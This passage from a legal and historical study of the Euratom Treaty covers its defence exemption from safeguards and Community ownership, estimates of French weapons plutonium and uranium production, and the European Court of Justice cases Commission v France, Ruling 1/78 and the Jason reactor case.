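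The narrower reading also removes the problem of Community property inside French bombs, which had worried the treaty conference's secretariat. According to the secretariat's note on ownership in the CVCE archive, Community ownership would require only one additional article, because the draft had always allowed the Community to either sell or lease fissile material. In the signed treaty, the safeguards condition ends the Community's title before the plutonium reaches the bomb.

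The same condition weakened what the secretariat thought was perhaps the best argument for Community ownership, that it would outlast any particular system of inspection. Under Article 86, the Community still owns material when the inspectors' methods are out of date, because the material remains legally subject to safeguards. But where an exemption in the treaty forbids inspection, the Community has no ownership rights to fall back on.

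Safeguards can also apply to material that the Community does not own. Article 75 deals with processing contracts, including those under which a foreign customer sends material into the Community and later takes it out, as when a Japanese utility has its spent fuel reprocessed in France. Inspectors check such material while it is in the Community, but the ownership chapter does not apply to it.

### What the Community's title is worth

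Mathijsen asked what the Community's property right could mean "when all the attributes of property belong to others". Article 87 gives the holder of the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. The Community therefore owns little in the ordinary sense, because it can neither use the material nor stop the holder from using it up.

Articles 88 and 89 set up the Special Fissile Materials Financial Account, which the Supply Agency keeps in the Community's name. When plutonium worth 10 million euros that a company has separated becomes Community property, the Agency credits the company with 10 million and debits the Community. When the Community leaves the plutonium with the company, the Agency makes the opposite entry. The two entries cancel out, so the Community acquires the plutonium without paying for it. If the price then falls, the company bears the loss. Neither article provides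 an entry for material that leaves Community ownership because it has become exempt.

The treaty does give the Commission two powers that look more like an owner's. Under Article 80 it can require a holder to deposit surplus special fissile material (material neither in use nor ready for use) with the Agency or in a store it can supervise, but the depositary must return the material "forthwith" when the holder asks. Under Article 83 the Commission can withdraw material from a company that breaks the safeguards rules. An appeal suspends that sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The Commission also has to enforce it through national authorities, which led Vassanelli to doubt that the sanctions would work if ever needed. To take plutonium from a French state company, the Commission would need French officials to carry out the decision.

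Neither power depends on ownership. Both belong to the safeguards chapter, and Article 83 also applies to source materials, which the Community does not own under Article 86. The Community has no title to natural uranium, for example, yet inspectors account for it, the Agency has a right of option on it, and the Commission can withdraw it as a sanction. Under Article 57 the Agency can buy natural uranium outright, whereas exercising its option on plutonium gives it only the right to use and consume the material, because the Community already has title.

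Some consequences are left that do seem to come from title. Mathijsen identified three:

- Holders cannot alienate the material, that is, transfer the ownership of it to somebody else.
- If someone moves it out of the Community without authorisation, Euratom can reclaim it as owner.
- Nobody can subject it to an administrative or legal measure of constraint, such as seizure for a debt, without the Court's permission.

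He concluded that the right was essentially administrative, and therefore compatible with someone else's ownership of the same material. This mattered in practice because leasing nuclear fuel was cheaper than buying it in 1961, and Euratom could not have imported fuel that still belonged to a foreign lessor if Article 86 had given the Community ordinary ownership.

Laws in other countries also made state ownership seem less peculiar then than it does now. Brush's *Permanence of Powers* quotes the American Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made all special nuclear material the property of the United States. Mathijsen thought private ownership had been politically unacceptable when the Six drafted the treaty.

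Vassanelli quoted Bohm's view that Community ownership has none of the legal characteristics of traditional ownership, and he accepted that users kept all the economic advantages. But he defended the arrangement. He argued that if each government had owned the material on its own territory, countries with little of it would have fallen behind the others, and foreign suppliers would have been more reluctant to deal with Europe.

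The critics are mostly right. The safeguards chapter lets the Commission inspect, require deposits and impose sanctions, and the supply chapter gives the Agency its control over trade. Title adds something when material has left Community territory and inspectors can no longer follow it. The terms of Britain's withdrawal from Euratom support this. At the end of 2020, title to the special fissile material in Britain passed to whoever already had the right to use it. But if that user was in one of the remaining member states, the Community kept the right to require a deposit, conclude supply contracts for the material, and exercise any other right that ownership would have given it.

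For defence material, then, the loss of Community title costs Euratom rather little. What matters is the loss of inspection, which causes it.

### Defence secrets

Articles 24 to 27 are secrecy rules written on the assumption that the Community will handle military information. Article 24 covers information from Euratom's own research programme whose disclosure could harm a member state's defence interests. The Commission gives it a provisional security grading and passes it to the member states at once. They have three months to reply, after which the highest grading any of them requested applies. Only a unanimous Council can then lower the grading or declassify the information.

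Articles 25 and 26 concern patents. A state that reports a nuclear patent application to the Commission also indicates whether defence reasons call for a security grading. The Commission still forwards the report to the other governments, which must protect it at the level the first state requested. The report can go on to a company only if the first state consents, and that state may refuse only on defence grounds. If a patent application relates to classified information from Euratom's own research programme, the applicant needs every member's consent to file it outside the Community, though a government that stays silent for six months counts as consenting. Article 27 makes the state that demanded secrecy responsible for compensating the inventor.

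These rules limit who may see secret information, but they do not exempt military research from the treaty. France's partners would learn that a secret patent existed and, in many cases, what was in it, so a government could keep a warhead design from its allies more reliably by not patenting it.

The articles also give no general right to withhold safeguards information. An operator who must declare a plant's technical features under Article 78, or keep records under Article 79, cannot use Article 24 to avoid doing so. Bourgès-Maunoury had wanted exceptions for weapons work throughout the treaty. He got them for secrecy and safeguards, and the safeguards exception also applies to ownership. The supply chapter, which requires producers to offer their material to the Agency, has no exception for defence.

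Article 62 of that chapter lets a producer keep the special fissile material it has produced and use it "within the limits of his own requirements", though safeguards still apply. A single organisation that both separated plutonium and built warheads could argue that the warheads were among its own requirements. Article 75 also lets one organisation send material to another for processing and take it back without a supply contract. It only has to notify the Agency of the arrangement and the quantities.

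### Changing the rules

Two articles allow the Council to change these chapters without a new treaty. Article 85 covers the procedures for applying safeguards, and Article 90 covers the provisions on ownership. Both require new circumstances, a request from a member state or the Commission, a proposal from the Commission, consultation of the European Parliament, and a unanimous vote.

Article 85 is narrower than Article 90. It allows changes to "the procedures for applying the safeguards", and the defence exemption is hardly a procedure, since it determines which material the safeguards cover. Abolishing the exemption would probably take an ordinary treaty amendment. Article 90 seems to let the Council rewrite the ownership rules. In theory, the Council could vote to make the Community the owner of France's warhead plutonium even though Community inspectors would still have no right to see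 it.

The unanimity rule lets France block any such change, but it also prevents France from using Article 85 to loosen the inspection procedures unless every other government agrees. In practice, the rule has favoured the existing text. Brush found that by 1973 the Council had never adopted an amendment under Article 76, the equivalent provision for the supply chapter, although the treaty had envisaged a review after seven years.

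### A hundred kilograms of plutonium

A hypothetical case shows how the articles fit together. A French plant reprocesses spent fuel and separates 100 kilograms of plutonium. The operator declares 60 kilograms for reactor fuel and 40 for defence. A military workshop turns 34 of the 40 kilograms into warhead parts and keeps the other 6 as scrap to melt down and use again. Years later the armed forces retire some of the warheads, and the state sends 30 kilograms of the plutonium back to the civil industry. If special processing begins at the door of the military workshop, the position is as follows:

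| Stage | Do safeguards apply? | Who has title? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg leaves the separation line | Yes | The Community |
| 60 kg waits in store and then becomes reactor fuel | Yes | The Community |
| 40 kg waits in the civil store for the military workshop | Yes | The Community |
| 40 kg is in the workshop | No | Whoever French law designates |
| 34 kg is in warheads, in a military store under an operational plan | No | Whoever French law designates |
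| 30 kg is back in a civil plant as material for reactor fuel | Yes | The Community |

Declaring the material for defence use does not by itself change its treatment under the treaty. Inspectors can weigh the 40 kilograms until they reach the workshop. If the material is not being used, the Commission could ask for it to be deposited under Article 80, though it would have to return it on request. When the material leaves the civil plant, the plant's books record a shipment of 40 kilograms and a remaining stock of 60, so inspectors know how much has left, but they cannot follow it any further.

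Read literally, the exemption does not cover finished parts waiting to leave the factory. Suppose the 34 kilograms of finished parts spend six months on a shelf there. They are no longer being processed and are not yet in a military establishment under an operational plan, so safeguards and Community title apply again for those six months. No government would let inspectors in to look at finished warhead parts. It would reply that processing continues until delivery, which is hard to disprove from the text.

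The treaty has no clause about returning military material to civil use, so the rule has to be inferred. Once the state intends the 30 kilograms of plutonium for reactor fuel, the material no longer meets a defence requirement, and Article 84 no longer exempts it from safeguards. It then satisfies both conditions of Article 86, because it is special fissile material produced by someone in a member state and is subject to safeguards. The timing is less clear. The change could happen when the government changes its mind, when the plutonium leaves the depot, or when it arrives at the civil plant.

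The inspectors can measure the plutonium that arrives, and they now have 90 of the original 100 kilograms on their books. The other 10 should be the 6 kilograms of scrap and the 4 still in warheads, but the inspectors have only the state's word for that. In an ordinary plant, a shortfall of 10 kilograms of plutonium would count as material unaccounted for and start an investigation. Here, a lawful weapons programme would be expected to produce the same shortfall, so the inspectors could not tell if someone had stolen 2 of those kilograms from the workshop.

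The result depends heavily on where special processing begins. If the exemption starts when material enters the workshop, the civil plant's own records give Euratom much of the information that Bourgès-Maunoury had been prepared to declare in 1956. If it starts in the reactor, the 40 kilograms of plutonium never appear in the accounts, and the 30 kilograms that come back look like new plutonium with no recorded source.

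### Four questions about an exemption

The same problems arise whenever a state accepts outside control of something dangerous and keeps a military part of it back. Four questions help in judging the terms:

1. What is exempt? It may be a material, a building, an organisation or a whole field of activity. An exemption for material is the narrowest of these, because everything else in the building stays open to inspection, but it works only if someone keeps track of which material is which.
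2. At what point does the exemption begin? An outsider can observe a physical event, such as a shipment to a workshop. An outsider cannot observe an intention, so an exemption that begins with one can begin whenever the state likes.
3. Who decides that this point has come, and can anyone else check? A right of appeal to a court is of limited use if the judges cannot see the evidence.
4. What happens when the thing returns to civil use? If the state has to report what went out and what came back, inspectors can at least compare the two figures. Without such a duty they have to start afresh with whatever arrives.

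## The French weapons programme and the Supply Agency dispute, 1958–1996

When the Euratom Treaty took effect on 1 January 1958, the French atomic energy agency (CEA) had been running a plutonium reactor at Marcoule, near Avignon, for two years. Its first reprocessing plant, on the same site, became fully operational that month. France did not need Euratom to start a weapons programme, so membership could at most affect what the programme cost, what material it could get and how other countries reacted.

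French engineers were working towards a bomb before the country's politicians fully supported one. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, the CEA secretly set up a Nuclear Explosives Committee in November 1954. After the Suez crisis, a further agreement authorised the CEA to do preparatory research on explosions, but left prototypes and tests to a later government decision. General Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June 1958, was the first leader to endorse the programme fully. France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960.

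### Plutonium from Marcoule

The first Marcoule reactor, G1, had a heat output of 46 megawatts. G2 and G3, of about 250 megawatts each, started up in 1958 and 1959 and made most of the plutonium in French weapons. All three ran on natural uranium, so the CEA did not depend on American enriched fuel. G2 and G3 also generated electricity for long periods.

France has kept the reactors' plutonium output secret. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculated it from an account of the French nuclear industry that a trade union published in 1980. The account lists how many tonnes of fuel went through the reactors each year and the fuel's average burnup, which is the heat each tonne gave off before the operators removed it. Multiplying the two gives the total heat, and each megawatt-day of heat corresponds to a little under a gram of plutonium. In 1959, 190 tonnes of fuel at 100 megawatt-days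 per tonne gave off 19,000 megawatt-days of heat, which corresponds to between 18 and 19 kilograms of plutonium.

Low burnup produces purer weapons material. In 1959 the plutonium was about 99 per cent plutonium-239. By 1977 burnup was twelve times as high and the share of plutonium-239 had fallen to just below 90 per cent, so the CEA may have been using G2 and G3 to make start-up fuel for other reactors. The panel estimates the lifetime output of G1, G2 and G3 at about 4 tonnes, or 3.2 tonnes without the less pure plutonium made after 1975. An earlier independent estimate was 2.9 tonnes. The higher figure depends on the union's data, which would be right only if G2 and G3 ran at 300 to 350 megawatts in the 1970s. Other sources give a maximum of 260 megawatts.

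The CIA was roughly right about France's early plutonium output, but its forecast for 1960 was too high. In November 1959 it estimated 15 to 25 kilograms by the middle of that year, rising to 100 kilograms in 1960, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)*. The union's data imply only about 31 kilograms for 1959 and 1960 together. That was still enough for the first bomb and several more, since France's 210 tests used about a tonne of plutonium, or roughly 5 kilograms each.

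Two more reactors at Marcoule, Célestin I and II, started up in 1967 and 1968 to make tritium. By the 1970s it was clear that they would make more tritium than the arsenal needed, and the CEA began using them partly to make plutonium. They may have produced 700 to 800 kilograms of plutonium between 1982 and 1991.

### Plutonium from power stations and Phénix

The CEA never built separate civil and military industries. It explained in its annual report for 1973 that it had to adapt military production to limit costs, by "taking advantage of technical progress and civilian programs". From 1974 the Marcoule reprocessing plant, UP1, separated plutonium from the spent fuel of Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, as well as plutonium for weapons.

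EDF's early power reactors at Chinon, Saint-Laurent and Bugey were similar to the Marcoule reactors but larger, and operators could make weapons plutonium in them by removing fuel early. The panel states that France did this, but does not know on what scale. Its upper estimate of 1.7 tonnes assumes a military share of each reactor's work, such as half for Chinon A1 and a tenth for Chinon A2 and A3. The estimate also includes a French-supplied reactor at Vandellós in Spain, which joined Euratom only in 1986. The true figure could be close to zero if EDF objected or the armed forces did not need the material. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *French Nuclear Facilities* (2001) gives a range of 500 to 2,000 kilograms.

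Phénix, which started up at Marcoule in 1973, was a breeder, a reactor that makes more fissile material than it consumes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials assumes that only the surplus went to weapons. By 1990 Phénix had consumed about 2,115 kilograms of fissile material and made 1.16 kilograms for each kilogram consumed, a surplus of about 340 kilograms. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the maximum at 1,400 kilograms by 1997 but says the real amount was probably much smaller. Both estimates are of what Phénix could have supplied. The evidence that it supplied anything is weaker, and the panel writes only that the military contribution is "widely believed".

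| Source | Years of operation | Weapons plutonium, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 and G3 | 1956–1984 | 3 to 4 |
| Célestin I and II | 1967–2009 | 0.75 |
| Phénix | 1973–2009 | 0.35 |
| Power reactors at Chinon, Saint-Laurent, Bugey and Vandellós | 1962–1994 | up to 1.7 |

Marcoule made about 4.6 tonnes of plutonium, based on the midpoint of each range. The panel estimates 7 tonnes for the whole programme, give or take one, but adding the full 1.7 tonnes from the power stations gives only 6.3. Its central estimate is therefore hard to reach from its component figures, though it is consistent with a leaked American estimate from 1999, which put the French stockpile at 6 to 7 tonnes. If the panel's total is right, about a quarter of French weapons plutonium came from reactors that supplied the public with electricity. The total is probably too high if those reactors contributed little. Outsiders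 still cannot tell which is the case, although Euratom inspectors had a treaty right to examine the civil plants throughout.

### Pierrelatte and the end of production

France needed highly enriched uranium for thermonuclear weapons and submarines. The CEA began building an enrichment complex at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, in 1960. The complex used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers and the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. Four plants worked in sequence, enriching the uranium to 2 per cent, 7 per cent, 25 per cent and 90 per cent or more. The first opened in 1964, and the complete chain was making weapons-grade uranium by 1967. Pierrelatte supplied the material for the first French thermonuclear test, in August 1968, and 25 per cent uranium for the reactor of the submarine *Le Redoutable*.

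No official figure for Pierrelatte's capacity exists either. Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units, of which a tonne of weapons uranium takes roughly 200,000. The International Panel on Fissile Materials compared several clues:

- The plant that supplied the uranium gas could support 300,000 to 450,000 units a year.
- Pierrelatte's electricity supply of 250 megawatts suggests anything from 200,000 to 600,000, depending on how inefficient the barriers were.
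- A British plant of similar size and power demand reached 400,000.

The estimate assumed that the plant produced an average of 300,000 separative work units a year, or 9 million over its life. About 2 million of those went into civil and submarine fuel. The remaining 7 million would make 35 tonnes of weapons uranium, plus or minus 5 tonnes.

From 1979 Pierrelatte also took uranium from Eurodif, a much larger safeguarded civil plant on the same site. When Eurodif reached 3.5 per cent enrichment in 1982, the CEA closed the two lower stages at Pierrelatte and used Eurodif's product as the feed for weapons uranium. From then on the civil plant did most of the enrichment for the military one. The treaty allowed this as long as the operators declared it and the uranium carried no peaceful-use condition. Eurodif's books should record the transfers and would allow a much better estimate of French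 production than electricity bills do.

France ended large-scale production of plutonium for weapons in 1992. It conducted its last nuclear test in January 1996. On 22 February, President Jacques Chirac's government announced that France had permanently stopped making fissile material for weapons, and Pierrelatte stopped producing highly enriched uranium that June. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy invited foreign experts to watch the dismantling of Pierrelatte and Marcoule. Several groups went, but there was apparently no serious discussion of how to verify what the plants had made.

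A large stock remained. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page now puts it at about 6 tonnes of plutonium and 25 ± 6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. In 2010 the panel calculated that 300 warheads would need about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium and 3 to 6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. It suggested that the excess came from an early-1980s plan for a much larger arsenal, which France never built.

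### The talks with West Germany and Italy

For a short time it seemed that France might develop its bomb jointly with Italy and West Germany. In 1957 the three countries made a military agreement whose sub-commissions worked on several kinds of weapon. The Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), a secret Italian collection of the sub-commissions' progress reports, includes the development of jointly owned nuclear weapons among the objectives. In August 1957 Isenbergh (1957), the atomic energy specialist at an American embassy, was already sending Washington papers on French-German work on advanced weapons.

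The other allies knew little about the agreement. The French ambassador in London reported that a British representative had asked which weapons it covered, whether the three governments had signed anything else, and how other countries might join (Chauvel, 1958, *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau*).

The Euratom Treaty did not prohibit the project, and its defence exemption could also have covered material in Italy or West Germany for a shared bomb. The obstacle for West Germany was its 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons.

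De Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power. The CEA's Francis Perrin later said that France's "constant policy since 1958" was not to give nuclear weapons to other countries or help them make any, according to a document at the Wilson Center. Even so, in May 1963 the CIA and the American Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy that the French had underestimated the cost of Pierrelatte and so had a reason to consider West German aid, according to another document there.

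### American uranium for peaceful use only

France's partners in Euratom had no weapons programmes and wanted cheap electricity, and the United States offered to help. Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, signed on 8 November 1958, provided for power stations with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts. The United States would lend up to 135 million dollars of their expected cost of 350 million. It would also sell the Community enriched uranium containing up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. Fuel for the power stations could be enriched to at most 20 per cent. Material enriched to up to 90 per cent was available only for research and materials testing, and the reactors that used it could hold no more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235.

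In return the Community guaranteed that nobody would use the material for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for "any other military purpose". The guarantee also covered equipment and any nuclear material recovered or produced using American supplies. If an Italian power station burned American uranium and a French plant reprocessed the spent fuel, France could not use the resulting plutonium in bombs. Euratom's own inspectors would check compliance, in consultation with the Americans.

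Washington still gave France some military help despite the ban. On 7 May 1959, six months after the Euratom agreement, the two governments signed a separate one under which the United States sold France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype submarine reactor, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. The Euratom agreement would have excluded a naval reactor as a military purpose, but the Americans were willing to supply the uranium directly, on their own terms. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how the Nixon administration later went further and secretly reversed its predecessors' policy of not cooperating with the French nuclear programme.

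### Did Euratom help the programme?

Euratom might have saved France money mainly through the joint enrichment plant. In November 1955, experts from the Six unanimously agreed that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium, and France wanted construction to start by early 1957, according to CVCE. The plan failed partly because of American pressure. CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant* explains that the plant also could not have competed with American prices, and that the other five countries feared political trouble if its uranium went into bombs.

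The CEA then offered to sell enriched uranium to Euratom in 1959, a year before construction began at Pierrelatte. The Commission could not accept because of the price, as it later explained in the case that led to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971). A long contract would have used civil money from the whole Community to support a plant that France was building for its armed forces.

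Shared research is unlikely to have made up the difference. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* describes how each government wanted to get back roughly what it had paid in, which spread the money thinly. The Community put its research centres in Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany. France may have saved something on civil research, but those savings seem unlikely to have paid for much of Marcoule or Pierrelatte.

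There is also no sign that Euratom supplied material for weapons. France had its own uranium mines and access to ore in its colonies, its first reactors needed no enriched uranium, and the Americans had closed off the Community's largest outside source. Because France had its own supply, Euratom did little to hinder the programme. By paying for its own plants, France avoided the dependence on a shared supply that Bourgès-Maunoury had feared in 1956.

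Political cover is the more plausible benefit. The other five members had signed a treaty that provided for military material, so none could complain that France's 1960 test had broken it. But France hardly disguised the programme once de Gaulle had endorsed it, and he did not treat Euratom as something he needed to protect. Étienne Hirsch, the French president of the Euratom Commission, offended him in 1961 by approaching the Americans on his own initiative, and did not get a second term.

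Membership therefore seems to have made little difference to how many weapons France could build or how soon. It gave France's partners less reason to object, but it also lost France some customers, who bought American reactors and fuel instead. France and the Commission eventually came into open conflict over the fuel market.

### Commission v France

When the drafters of 1957 gave the Supply Agency its exclusive right to conclude contracts, the market barely existed and they had to guess how it would develop. They therefore added a review clause, Article 76, to the supply chapter. Seven years after the treaty took effect, the Council could confirm the chapter as it stood. If it did not, it was to adopt new provisions.

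The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. The Commission had proposed amendments that November, but the Council neither confirmed the old rules nor agreed on new ones. France had warned at the time that the legal position would become uncertain. In November 1965 the government told French companies that the chapter no longer applied, according to Roemer (1971) in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer*, an independent opinion given to the judges before they decided the case.

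The CEA acted accordingly. Inspections in 1968 turned up a series of deals of which the Agency knew nothing:

| Other party | Material | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl nuclear centre, West Germany | 3,555 kg of uranium at 1.15 per cent | To France |
| Canada | Plutonium, amount not stated | To France |
| ENEL, the Italian electricity company | 116 kg of plutonium | To France |
| CNEN, the Italian nuclear research body | About 2,000 kg of uranium at 4.7 per cent | From France |
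| South Africa | Uranium for processing, amount not stated | To France |

The Commission wrote to the CEA in April 1969, and the CEA replied that it was following government policy. The Commission began formal proceedings in March 1970 and went to the European Court of Justice a year later. This was the first dispute over Euratom law between a Community institution and a member state.

France did not deny the deals. Its main defence was that the chapter had expired. It argued that Article 76 required new rules if the Council did not confirm the old ones, and that the Council could not in effect confirm them by doing nothing for six years. France added that, at the very least, the legal position was too unclear for anyone to convict a state of breaking the law, and that the Commission should have sued the Council for failing to act.

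This argument was respectable on the wording alone. Brush noted Roemer's view that the German and Dutch texts clearly showed that the chapter had survived, while the French and Italian texts were less clear. But the clause had no expiry date, and the Commission had a good answer based on the voting rules. The Council could confirm the chapter by a simple majority but needed unanimity to adopt new provisions. That makes sense if confirmation merely made permanent rules already in force, but it would be odd if a simple majority could revive rules that had lapsed.

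France's second defence was that the chapter had become a formality. The drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but there was a glut. Since 1960 users had negotiated contracts for natural uranium directly with sellers, and the Agency counted as having concluded a contract if it raised no objection within eight days. France claimed that the Agency had never objected. Enriched uranium came almost entirely from the American Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to know the user and purpose of each purchase, so the Agency did not pool those orders either. France, which had built an expensive enrichment plant and could not sell the output to its neighbours, also complained that the Agency had let users sign contracts of 20 to 25 years with the Americans and had given Community producers no preference even at equal prices.

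The Commission replied that Europe got better terms from a near-monopoly by negotiating together, and that a state which opted out gave its companies an unfair advantage. It also argued that supply, safeguards and ownership were three parts of one system. France answered that safeguards worked well by themselves. The facts of the case supported France on this point, because the safeguards inspectors had found the deals without relying on the supply chapter.

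The judges ruled against France on 14 December 1971, holding that "it cannot be presumed that provisions of the Treaty have lapsed." The members had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, and only an express provision of the treaty could return those powers to the states. Article 76 was not such a provision; it allowed the Council to adapt the supply system, and the old rules stayed in force provisionally until the Council did so. The judges agreed that the Agency had not been able to set a market price by balancing supply and demand, but held that a rule remains binding even if the market has made it less necessary. If France had found the law unclear, it could itself have sued the Council.

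The Court sided with France only on the Commission's complaint that it had withheld annual reports on uranium prospecting and mining since 1964. It dismissed that complaint because the CEA published much of this information and the Commission could not explain what was missing.

### Were any of the deals military?

Nothing in the judgment or in Roemer's opinion supports the view that the plutonium France secretly bought was for bombs. The Commission did not allege a military use, and France did not claim that defence needs excused its conduct. The only military purpose mentioned in the judgment is that of Pierrelatte, which the Commission described as built for the French military programme.

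The materials differ in how much they could have contributed to French weapons. The 4.7 per cent uranium went to Italy, so it cannot have ended up in a French weapon. The uranium from Kahl was not nearly enriched enough for a bomb, though in principle Pierrelatte could have enriched it further. Even with no losses, the roughly 41 kilograms of uranium-235 in the Kahl material would have made about 45 kilograms of weapons uranium. That is about two weeks of Pierrelatte's average output, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates it. The South African contract is harder to judge because the amount of uranium is unknown. France maintained that it had only agreed to process the uranium and had not bought it.

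There is more reason to suspect the plutonium, because 116 kilograms would be enough for more than twenty weapons at 5 kilograms each. But it came from an electricity company, so the fuel had probably stayed in the reactor too long to produce good weapons plutonium. France also had little need of it for bombs, since by the panel's figures G1, G2 and G3 produced 264 kilograms in 1968 alone, about 96 per cent of it plutonium-239. The CEA had a civil use for plutonium in its breeder programme, where Phénix would need a large first load of fuel.

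The Commission learned of the deals from inspection reports, which is further evidence, though not conclusive. Inspectors could have found the German and Italian transactions in the other party's books. The Canadian plutonium had no other party inside the Community, so they most likely found it at a French site open to them. If so, it was under safeguards at the time and not in a weapons workshop, though this does not prove where it went afterwards.

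On this evidence the deals were probably civil, and the export to CNEN almost certainly was. Perhaps more revealingly, the Commission did not accuse the CEA of failing to offer the Agency any of its weapons material, although Marcoule and Pierrelatte were making it by the tonne and the supply chapter has no defence exception. The Commission may have thought that Article 62, which lets producers keep material for their own needs, covered the case. It may also have decided that it could not win a dispute over French bombs.

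### What the judgment changed

The judgment settled the legal question and ordered France to pay the costs of the case, but it did not cancel the contracts or impose a fine. France had by then ignored the supply chapter for six years. After the judgment, the Council still did not adopt new rules. Article 76 remains in the treaty with its seven-year clause, and the provisions that the judges described as temporary are still in force more than half a century later.

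The ruling was more important outside the supply chapter. Brush, a lawyer at the American Atomic Energy Commission, saw it as a constitutional decision. He reasoned that if even the Supply Agency, a minor body subordinate to the Euratom Commission, had permanent powers, then no government could take back a power merely because the Community had failed to use or renew it. He also drew the stronger conclusion that a state may no longer exercise a function it has handed to the Community.

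This principle counts against a broad military exemption. If states recover powers only through an express provision, their control over military material should extend only as far as Article 84 and the clauses that depend on it. France lost the case without arguing that the treaty does not apply to military activity at all, an argument that would have tested this limit.

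## The court cases on military reactors

Three decades after France lost to the Commission, Britain argued, with France's support, that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military activity at all. The Court of Justice accepted the argument in April 2005. In the intervening years, the Court had interpreted the Community's powers over nuclear material very broadly in a case about protecting that material from theft.

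### Ruling 1/78

In the late 1970s, governments at the IAEA were drafting a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage. In June 1978, Belgium asked the Court whether Euratom's members could join without the Community. It made the request under Article 103 of the Euratom treaty, which bars a member from concluding an agreement that would impede the treaty until it has satisfied the Commission or complied with a ruling of the Court.

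In *Ruling 1/78*, issued on 14 November 1978, the European Court of Justice held that member states could join the convention only if the Community joined alongside them for matters within its own powers. The court accepted that holders of special fissile material have wide rights to use it, but reasoned that Community ownership still lets the Community protect the public interest in how they manage it. It read "safeguards" broadly enough to include physical protection, since a thief diverts plutonium from its declared use just as a dishonest operator does. It also held that member states could no longer, alone or together, accept obligations that restricted powers they had given to the Community.

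Mathijsen had called the Community's title essentially administrative, but the judges clearly gave it more weight. In practice, the states went on guarding the material. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told parliament that the government had "a clear responsibility" to protect nuclear materials in Britain, and that the Community must be associated with its members in accepting the convention (Hansard, 17 January 1979). That July, an MP asked what the ruling meant for the ownership of fissile material and the defence of nuclear establishments. Benn's successor, David Howell, replied that the issues were complex and the government was still considering them (Hansard, 9 July 1979).

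The ruling did not decide who controls defence material. A Foreign Office minister pointed out that the convention dealt with material for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 11 December 1978), so the judges did not need to address defence material. But if member states cannot take back powers they have transferred, it matters whether they ever transferred any power over military activity.

### The Jason reactor

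Jason was a small reactor that the British defence ministry ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996, to train staff and do research for the navy's nuclear submarines. It stood in a seventeenth-century building by Christopher Wren. *TJCE*, a commentary on the Court's military cases (Verdú Baeza, 2006), gives the reactor's power as 10 kilowatts, about that of three or four electric kettles.

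When the ministry decommissioned the reactor, the Commission asked for general data on the plan to dispose of its radioactive waste. It relied on Article 37, which requires a member state to give the Commission enough data on "any plan" for such disposal to determine whether the plan could contaminate the water, soil or airspace of another member state. The Commission then consults a group of experts and delivers an opinion within six months. Britain refused to supply the data, and the Commission took Britain to court in Case C-61/03.

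The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 75* (2005) summarises both sides' arguments. The Commission argued that protecting people from radiation is an indivisible aim, because contamination does the same harm whether it comes from a power station or a naval college. Britain replied that the whole treaty covers only civil uses, and that its health chapter cannot apply more widely than the others.

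On 28 August 2003, France was granted leave to intervene in support of Britain. The two countries were the only member states with military nuclear programmes, and France arguably had more at stake. Britain's Jason reactor was tiny, while France had to dismantle the plutonium reactors at Marcoule and the enrichment complex at Pierrelatte. A judgment for the Commission would have given the Commission a claim to data on the waste from military plants whose output France had always kept secret.

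### How the Court reached total exclusion

On 12 April 2005 the Court dismissed the Commission's case and ordered it to pay Britain's costs. InforMEA's *Commission of the European Communities, applicant, v. United Kingdom* (2005), an abstract in a database of environmental law, and Verdú Baeza's commentary together give the main steps of the argument:

1. The preamble refers to peace, to the prosperity of the signatories' peoples and to the peaceful development of atomic energy. The signatories therefore meant to stress the treaty's non-military character.
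2. Applying the treaty to military installations and research programmes could compromise essential national defence interests.
3. The same states signed the EEC Treaty on the same day and put clauses in it to protect those interests. The Euratom Treaty has no such clauses.
4. It is inconceivable that the states gave up this protection without saying so.
5. Military activities therefore fall outside the Euratom Treaty altogether.

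The preamble only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. It describes what the signatories hoped to promote, and a treaty can promote civil nuclear power while also protecting people from military waste. In another recital, which the European Court of Justice had quoted in *Commission v Council* (2002), the signatories said they were anxious to create the conditions of safety needed to "eliminate hazards to the life and health of the public". That wording is not limited to civil hazards.

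The comparison with the EEC Treaty is a better argument. Article 223 of that treaty lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Euratom Treaty has no clause that general, but it does protect defence interests in particular situations, including in the third paragraph of Article 84 and the secrecy rules in Articles 24 to 27. The drafters may have intended to protect defence interests only in those situations.

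The negotiations support this second explanation. The treaty conference's secretariat said it had drafted the whole text to cover military as well as peaceful uses. Bourgès-Maunoury, the minister responsible for the French bomb, had been willing in 1956 to accept common rules on waste that left military sites, and the Commission wanted something similar from Britain in 2003. Since he was willing to accept such rules, it is hard to call it inconceivable that the states agreed to them.

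Adenauer's broad concession of November 1956, however, is closer to the Court's reading than to the treaty's text. Verdú Baeza also finds the outcome consistent with the Court's other judgments of the period, which in principle kept national defence outside Community law. In later rulings on data retention, the Court gave states less latitude on national security.

### The problem of Article 84

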